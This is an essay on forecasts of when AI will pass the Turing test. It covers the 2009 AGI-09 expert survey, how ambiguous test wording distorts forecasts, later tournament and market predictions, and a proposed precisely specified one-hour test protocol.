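*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Washington DC. Eleven were academics, including six PhD students, and 17 of the 21 said they were actively doing AI research. AI Impacts cautions that such a conference probably attracts people who expect human-level AI unusually soon.

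The researchers asked when AI would reach four milestones, which they later summarised like this:

- the Turing test, which a machine would pass "by carrying on a conversation well enough to pass as a human"
- problem-solving at the level of a third-grade schoolchild
- scientific work good enough for a Nobel prize
- superhuman intelligence

Respondents gave a best guess for each milestone, along with the dates by which they were 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% confident that AI would have reached it. AI Impacts treats the best guesses as 50% dates, though one respondent seems to have understood the term differently. For the Turing test, the median dates were 2020 for 10%, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Asking people to imagine $100 billion in extra funding changed their answers by only a few years. (Because of a typing error, some people had to imagine $1 billion.)

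The summary of the Turing test milestone doesn't specify the test's length, the type of judge or the pass mark. The researchers gave their advice about the one-hour version verbally, and perhaps only to people who asked. AI Impacts therefore considers it unclear which versions the respondents had in mind. Someone who didn't ask might have imagined five minutes with a stranger or an afternoon with a psychologist.

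A median forecast can change a great deal if a few respondents interpret the test differently. Suppose ten respondents imagine an easy test and answer 2020, while eleven imagine a hard one and answer 2050. The median is the 11th answer in order, 2050. If one person switches to the easy test, the median drops to 2020, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. Real answers are more spread out, so the effect would usually be smaller.

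In another part of the survey, the researchers asked how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if "the first AGI that can pass the Turing test" came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four respondents put the chance above 60% whoever built it, so they were presumably imagining a machine much more capable than a program that could only chat for five minutes.

Later readers have treated the dates as forecasts of human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* lists them in a table beside those from a later survey, in which a group labelled "TOP100" gave 2022, 2040 and 2075 for human-level AI. AI Impacts also groups the 2009 answers with surveys about "human-level AI (or a similar concept)". The two sets of dates are almost identical, but this is weak evidence of agreement if some of the 2009 respondents were thinking of an hour of small talk.

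### Would Nobel-quality science come first?

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that the experts strongly disagreed about the timing and order of the milestones. They agreed only that superhuman AI wouldn't come before the others.

The researchers expected Nobel-level science to come much later than social conversation, but some respondents expected the opposite. One argued that a machine would have to "skillfully hide" its mental superiorities to pass the Turing test. Another said it would need all the intelligence of a Nobel-level AI and would also have to fake human irrationality, imperfection and emotions. A third thought many human habits, such as getting bored and being distracted by sexual attraction, would interfere with science, so imitating them might be harder than creative thinking.

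The third respondent later explained which test he had in mind, in a blog post with the same title as the researchers' article, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). He had always assumed that the judges would understand psychiatry, brain function and AI well enough to expose a machine fairly quickly. Two respondents who agreed about AI could therefore order the milestones differently. One with this test in mind could easily put it after Nobel-quality science, while one who imagined a chat with a stranger could put it before.

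He suspected that ELIZA had influenced the others, since 42% of them expected a machine to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years and only 38% expected third-grade ability in that time. But with 21 respondents, the four-point gap is about one person.

Differences between the tests probably explain only part of the disagreement, because a machine has to hide its abilities in a short test too. But GPT-4.5 needed only a persona prompt to hide them from lay judges for five minutes. The respondents' argument that imitating a human is harder than doing science therefore depends heavily on the test having better judges or more time.

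Goertzel and colleagues instead took the disagreement as a sign that intelligence has many dimensions and that AI could reach the milestones in various orders. That may also be true, and they could have distinguished the two explanations by asking each respondent to describe the test.

### Forecasts with written criteria

Later forecasters have usually been given more detail. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, one question was when a single system would reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test and also answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

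In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety used a different definition. The group asked when someone would develop a system "capable of passing the adversarial Turing test" against a "top-5%" human who could consult experts.

Users of Metaculus and Manifold have forecast the wager's outcome, and Barnett wrote the Metaculus question. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists a second Manifold market, on whether an AI will pass the wager's version of the test by the end of 2029. Metaculus users have also made forecasts on Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test and on two questions about general AI. One of these, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), includes the Loebner silver-medal test.

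| Forecast | Date of the figure | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Turing test, 2009 survey | March 2009 | 10% by 2020, 50% by 2040, 90% by 2075 |
| Two-hour adversarial test and three other criteria, 2022 tournament | 31 October 2022 | Median 2060 (superforecasters), 2046 (experts) |
| Samotsvety's definition | 21 January 2023 | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050, 81% by 2100 |
| Wager, Metaculus | 30 October 2025 | 85% chance of a pass before 2030 |
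| Kurzweil wins the wager, Manifold | July 2025 | 60% |
| Machine passes the wager's test, Manifold | 10 June 2026 | 54% |
| Long, informed, adversarial test, Metaculus | February 2025 | Median 4 December 2028 |
| The same | 17 October 2025 | Median 10 May 2029 |
| "Weakly general AI", Metaculus | 31 August 2025 | Median 19 April 2027 |
| The same | 30 October 2025 | Median 17 October 2027 |
| The same | 26 July 2026 | Median 23 August 2028 |
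| "General AI", Metaculus | 31 October 2022 | Median 2040 |
| The same | 26 July 2026 | Median October 2032 |

In October 2025, Metaculus users gave a machine an 85% chance of passing the wager's test before 2030. For Barnett's long, informed, adversarial test, the Metaculus median was May 2029 and the upper quartile was October 2033, which implies a chance of perhaps 55% to 60% by the end of 2029. Both tests involve two hours of questioning. Barnett's requires expert judges but has a lenient pass mark, so difficulty alone may not explain the gap. Other possible reasons are that the Long Now Foundation has to hold a final session in 2029, whereas nobody has to organise Barnett's test, and that the two questions attracted different numbers of forecasters, 525 and 175.

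The Manifold figures for the wager are well below 85%, although the latest is from a different month and a different crowd. One trader offered a possible reason for doubt in a comment on Manifold's "AGI When?" market, arguing that nobody would train an AI to lie as much as the test requires. GPT-4.5's performance weakens this argument, because the model impersonated people successfully when given a persona prompt, without special training, though a company could still train its models to refuse.

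The "weakly general AI" forecast has changed a lot. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* reports that the median was 2050 in early 2020 and later October 2042, then fell to January 2026 within about a year. That date has now passed. On 31 August 2025 the Metaculus median was April 2027, and by 26 July 2026 it was 16 months later than that. The expected date therefore went from about 20 months away to 25 months away.

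During the same period, Jones and Bergen published a pass in fifteen-minute games. If that result had any effect on the forecast, it should have brought the date closer. Forecasters may have started to doubt that anyone would run a test that counts. They may also have lost confidence in one of the other three tasks, but we can't tell which from the median.

Some of the disagreement among forecasters is about AI itself and can't be explained by unclear wording. The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament read the same criteria, but their medians were 14 years apart. On the same date, Metaculus users expected "general AI" in 2040, twenty years earlier than the superforecasters did, even though the Metaculus question also requires robotic abilities.

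### What the 2026 result settles

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) wanted to restate predictions about AI so that evidence could prove them wrong. They thought Kurzweil's prediction that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" already met this standard. But when another author predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, they insisted on working out what would count as one.

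A forecast about the Turing test should specify which version it means. Armstrong and Sotala describe Turing's own forecast in one place as a 30% pass rate by 2000, and in another as an AI passing the test by 2000. A machine could have achieved one without the other. Kurzweil published rules for his bet, so a reader who knows them can check his prediction, but without them the prediction could refer to any version of the test.

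The next table compares the wordings by applying each one to the 2026 PNAS study, in which GPT-4.5 won 73% of five-minute games and GPT-5 won 59% of fifteen-minute ones. "Yes" means that the study meets the stated condition, and "no" means that it clearly doesn't, so the forecast remains open. "Undecidable" means that reasonable people could reach different answers from the same wording.

| Wording | Settled? | Reason |
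|---|---|---|
| Turing's forecast of 70% accuracy at most after five minutes | Yes | Interrogators were right 27% of the time against GPT-4.5, though about 25 years after his date |
| 2009 survey, if it means five minutes | Yes | GPT-4.5 exceeded even a 50% pass mark |
| 2009 survey, if it means one hour | No | The longest games lasted fifteen minutes |
| 2009 survey, as the researchers summarised it | Undecidable | No length, judges or pass mark |
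| "A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | Undecidable | No version stated |
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | No | Only the foundation's own test counts |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | No | Too short, and the judges weren't experts |
| Silver-medal test for "weakly general AI" | Undecidable | Long enough for the 2008 contest, too short for the 2018 one |
| Two-hour test for "general AI" | No | Too short, and text only |
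| Two-hour test in the 2022 tournament | No | Too short |
| Samotsvety's definition | Undecidable | Depends on what a machine could do in a test nobody has run |
| Manifold's "high quality" test | Undecidable | The same, with two possible protocols |

Passing the silver-medal test wouldn't be enough to settle the question about weakly general AI, because the same system also has to complete the other three tasks.

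We can't score the 2009 medians without choosing what counts as passing. If the respondents meant a five-minute test, a machine passed in 2025. A straight line between their 10% date of 2020 and their 50% date of 2040 gives a chance of about 20% by then, so their forecast was somewhat late. If they meant an hour, a machine may not have passed yet, and 2040 could still turn out to be too early or too late. If a 30% score in a restricted contest is enough, PC Therapist passed 18 years before the survey. The respondents clearly had something harder than that in mind, but we can't tell from this how much harder.

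The same uncertainty affects arguments about recent results. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, objects that a machine that fools many people some of the time might not fool "a trained judge for hours". Rahimov and colleagues say that such passes show only that AI can do well on "a very simple version" of the test. Both objections are fair if a forecast specifies trained judges or long conversations, but neither is a reason to deny that a forecast about five-minute conversations came true.

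Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who deny that language models have passed the Turing test from those who accept that they have but deny that the models are intelligent. A better-worded forecasting question could settle whether models have passed, but people would still disagree about intelligence under any protocol, so forecasters shouldn't use the question to resolve that.

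### Why the questions stay open

Several of these questions do not distinguish between what a machine could do and what one has done. Suppose there is a 90% chance that some machine will be able to pass by 2030, and a 60% chance that someone will test it properly by then if it can. The chance of an actual pass is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. Two forecasters who agree on both probabilities could therefore answer 90% and 54%, depending on whether they read "pass" as "could pass" or "has passed".

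CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, describes the Turing test as largely abandoned as a formal AI benchmark years ago. If so, researchers may have little reason to organise a two-hour test, and a forecasting question about one could stay open long after machines are able to pass it. Forecasters who notice this have to predict academic fashions and funding as well as progress in AI.

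The wager avoids much of this problem because it has an organiser and a deadline. But one of the bettors could still concede without a test. If Kapor conceded, Manifold's market on whether Kurzweil wins would presumably resolve in Kurzweil's favour, but it isn't clear how the market on whether an AI passes would resolve. *How hard should the Turing test be?* reported in 2014 that Kurzweil had not conceded. Neither the bettors nor the foundation seem to have said publicly that the results of 2025 and 2026 change anything.

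The test that a forecast depends on can also disappear. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) closed as "Ambiguous" after 33 days. By then five people had forecast, and Metaculus' median date for the medal was July 2031. Other questions still depend on the medal. Metaculus' *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) asks how long it will then take to develop AGI. In October 2025, the median answer from 41 forecasters was 1.3 years, but nobody can date the start of that period without first deciding what the silver test was.

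When a forecasting question doesn't specify the judges or the pass mark, someone has to decide them later. Metaculus's administrators decide whether a test was well designed for both the "general AI" question and Barnett's. Longterm Wiki quotes a rule that a single demonstration is then enough, so forecasters have to guess the administrators' standards.

The Verge Today's *Ray kurzweil and others say turing test not passed* quotes Kurzweil's prediction that machines able to pass would "not arrive on a single day", because people define the test differently. He expected a period of claims that knowledgeable observers, probably including himself, would debunk. This describes events since 2014 fairly well, but it also means that nobody can put a date on his own forecast without first specifying a protocol for the test.

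### Detectable machines can still change the economy

Even a perfectly specified adversarial test may be a poor milestone for people who care about the effects of AI. Judges need only one reliable difference to tell the machine from the person. A machine might be able to do most office work and still fail every time because it never makes a careless mistake or loses its temper. If so, it could transform the economy, or become dangerous, years before it passed the test.

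A machine could also pass without having much effect. Regulations might prevent companies from using it, or it might cost more than the people it could replace. The superforecasters of 2022 seem to have expected something like this. Their median date for a system that would pass the two-hour test and meet the other criteria was 2060, but they gave only a 2.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2100. The experts put the chance at 19%.

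Samotsvety's forecasters accepted that their definition was imperfect, but replied that they had told participants to follow it in spirit so that edge cases wouldn't distort the answers. This is reasonable for a small group whose members know what they are trying to forecast, but it works badly for a public question, because strangers who disagree about its spirit have no other way to settle the disagreement.

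Other measures have problems too. Economic growth is easy to look up, but it may lag years behind what machines can do, and it leaves out much of the value of free services such as Wikipedia. One proposal is to ask when world energy use will first be more than 30% above its level in any earlier year. This measure could capture a huge change even if AI harmed people and the economy collapsed, but it would miss a machine that did valuable work with little extra energy.

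Another question in the 2022 tournament made the philosopher Nick Bostrom the arbiter by asking whether he would affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this about a 1% chance by 2030 and a 21% chance by 2050. People could probably agree on whether he had said so, but the forecast depends on his opinions as well as on AI.

The objection is right about forecasts of growth, jobs or danger, which should measure those things directly. It is much weaker for forecasts of when people will no longer be able to tell whether they are talking to a person or a machine online. For that purpose, a machine hasn't reached the milestone if judges can still detect it, however much work it does.

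### A question two strangers could settle

The 2009 researchers wanted a test that chatbots couldn't game, and suggested an hour. A version of their question that keeps the hour and fills in the rest might read:

> In which year will the organisation named below first report that an AI system won at least 135 of 300 games in its annual one-hour Turing test? Give the years by which you think the chance is 10%, 50% and 90%.

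These rules would go with it:

1. The interrogator types to one human and one machine, side by side, for 60 minutes. The interrogator asks each at least 30 questions, then has to pick the human. The organisation replaces any game that a person abandons.
2. Interrogators and human witnesses are adult native speakers of the test's language who have never met. Each person plays once.
3. Interrogators first read a public guide to questions that have exposed machines. The interrogator and the human witness each receive $20, and another $20 if the interrogator picks the human.
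4. The organisation names one AI system each year and publishes its instructions before the first game. Nobody may change the system or help it after that.
5. In another 100 games, mixed in at random, ELIZA takes the machine's place. The year's result counts only if ELIZA wins fewer than 25.
6. The organisation publishes every transcript and verdict by 31 December. A year without a valid test counts as a year without a pass. If there are two such years in a row, the question is void.

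The pass mark is 135 wins out of 300, or 45%. A perfect imitator would reach it about 96% of the time, and a machine with a true win rate of 40% would reach it about 4% of the time. The minimum of 30 questions prevents an hour-long test from consisting of five questions with long pauses. The rules mention money and a guide instead of "good faith" or "expert-level understanding" because an outsider can check whether the organisation paid people and gave them the guide.

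Two people judging the published results independently should now reach the same answer, but resolving the question has become much more expensive. Paying two people in each of 400 games would cost between $16,000 and $32,000 a year, before staff and software. An annual test from 2009 to 2040, the respondents' median date, could have cost about $1 million in payments alone.

The precise question would also give some answers that seem wrong. A machine with 134 wins would fail while one with 135 would pass, though the difference is not meaningful. A machine might easily pass someone else's hour-long test in March but have to wait until December for the organisation's test, or never be chosen for it. Repeating the test also makes it more likely that a machine will pass by luck. If its win rate stayed at 40%, it would have about a one in three chance of passing at least once in ten annual tests.

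The rules would also become outdated. A guide that helps interrogators expose today's models might be useless in ten years. Keeping it unchanged would make the test easier to pass, but updating it would mean that forecasters no longer knew exactly what they were predicting.

Forecasters would also have to make new forecasts, because the 2009 dates don't apply to the new question. The respondent who imagined experts in psychiatry and AI might expect a machine to pass this test much earlier than the one he had in mind. Anyone who used "the Turing test" to mean general human-level ability would need a separate question, since a machine could win all 300 games without having to do Nobel-quality science.
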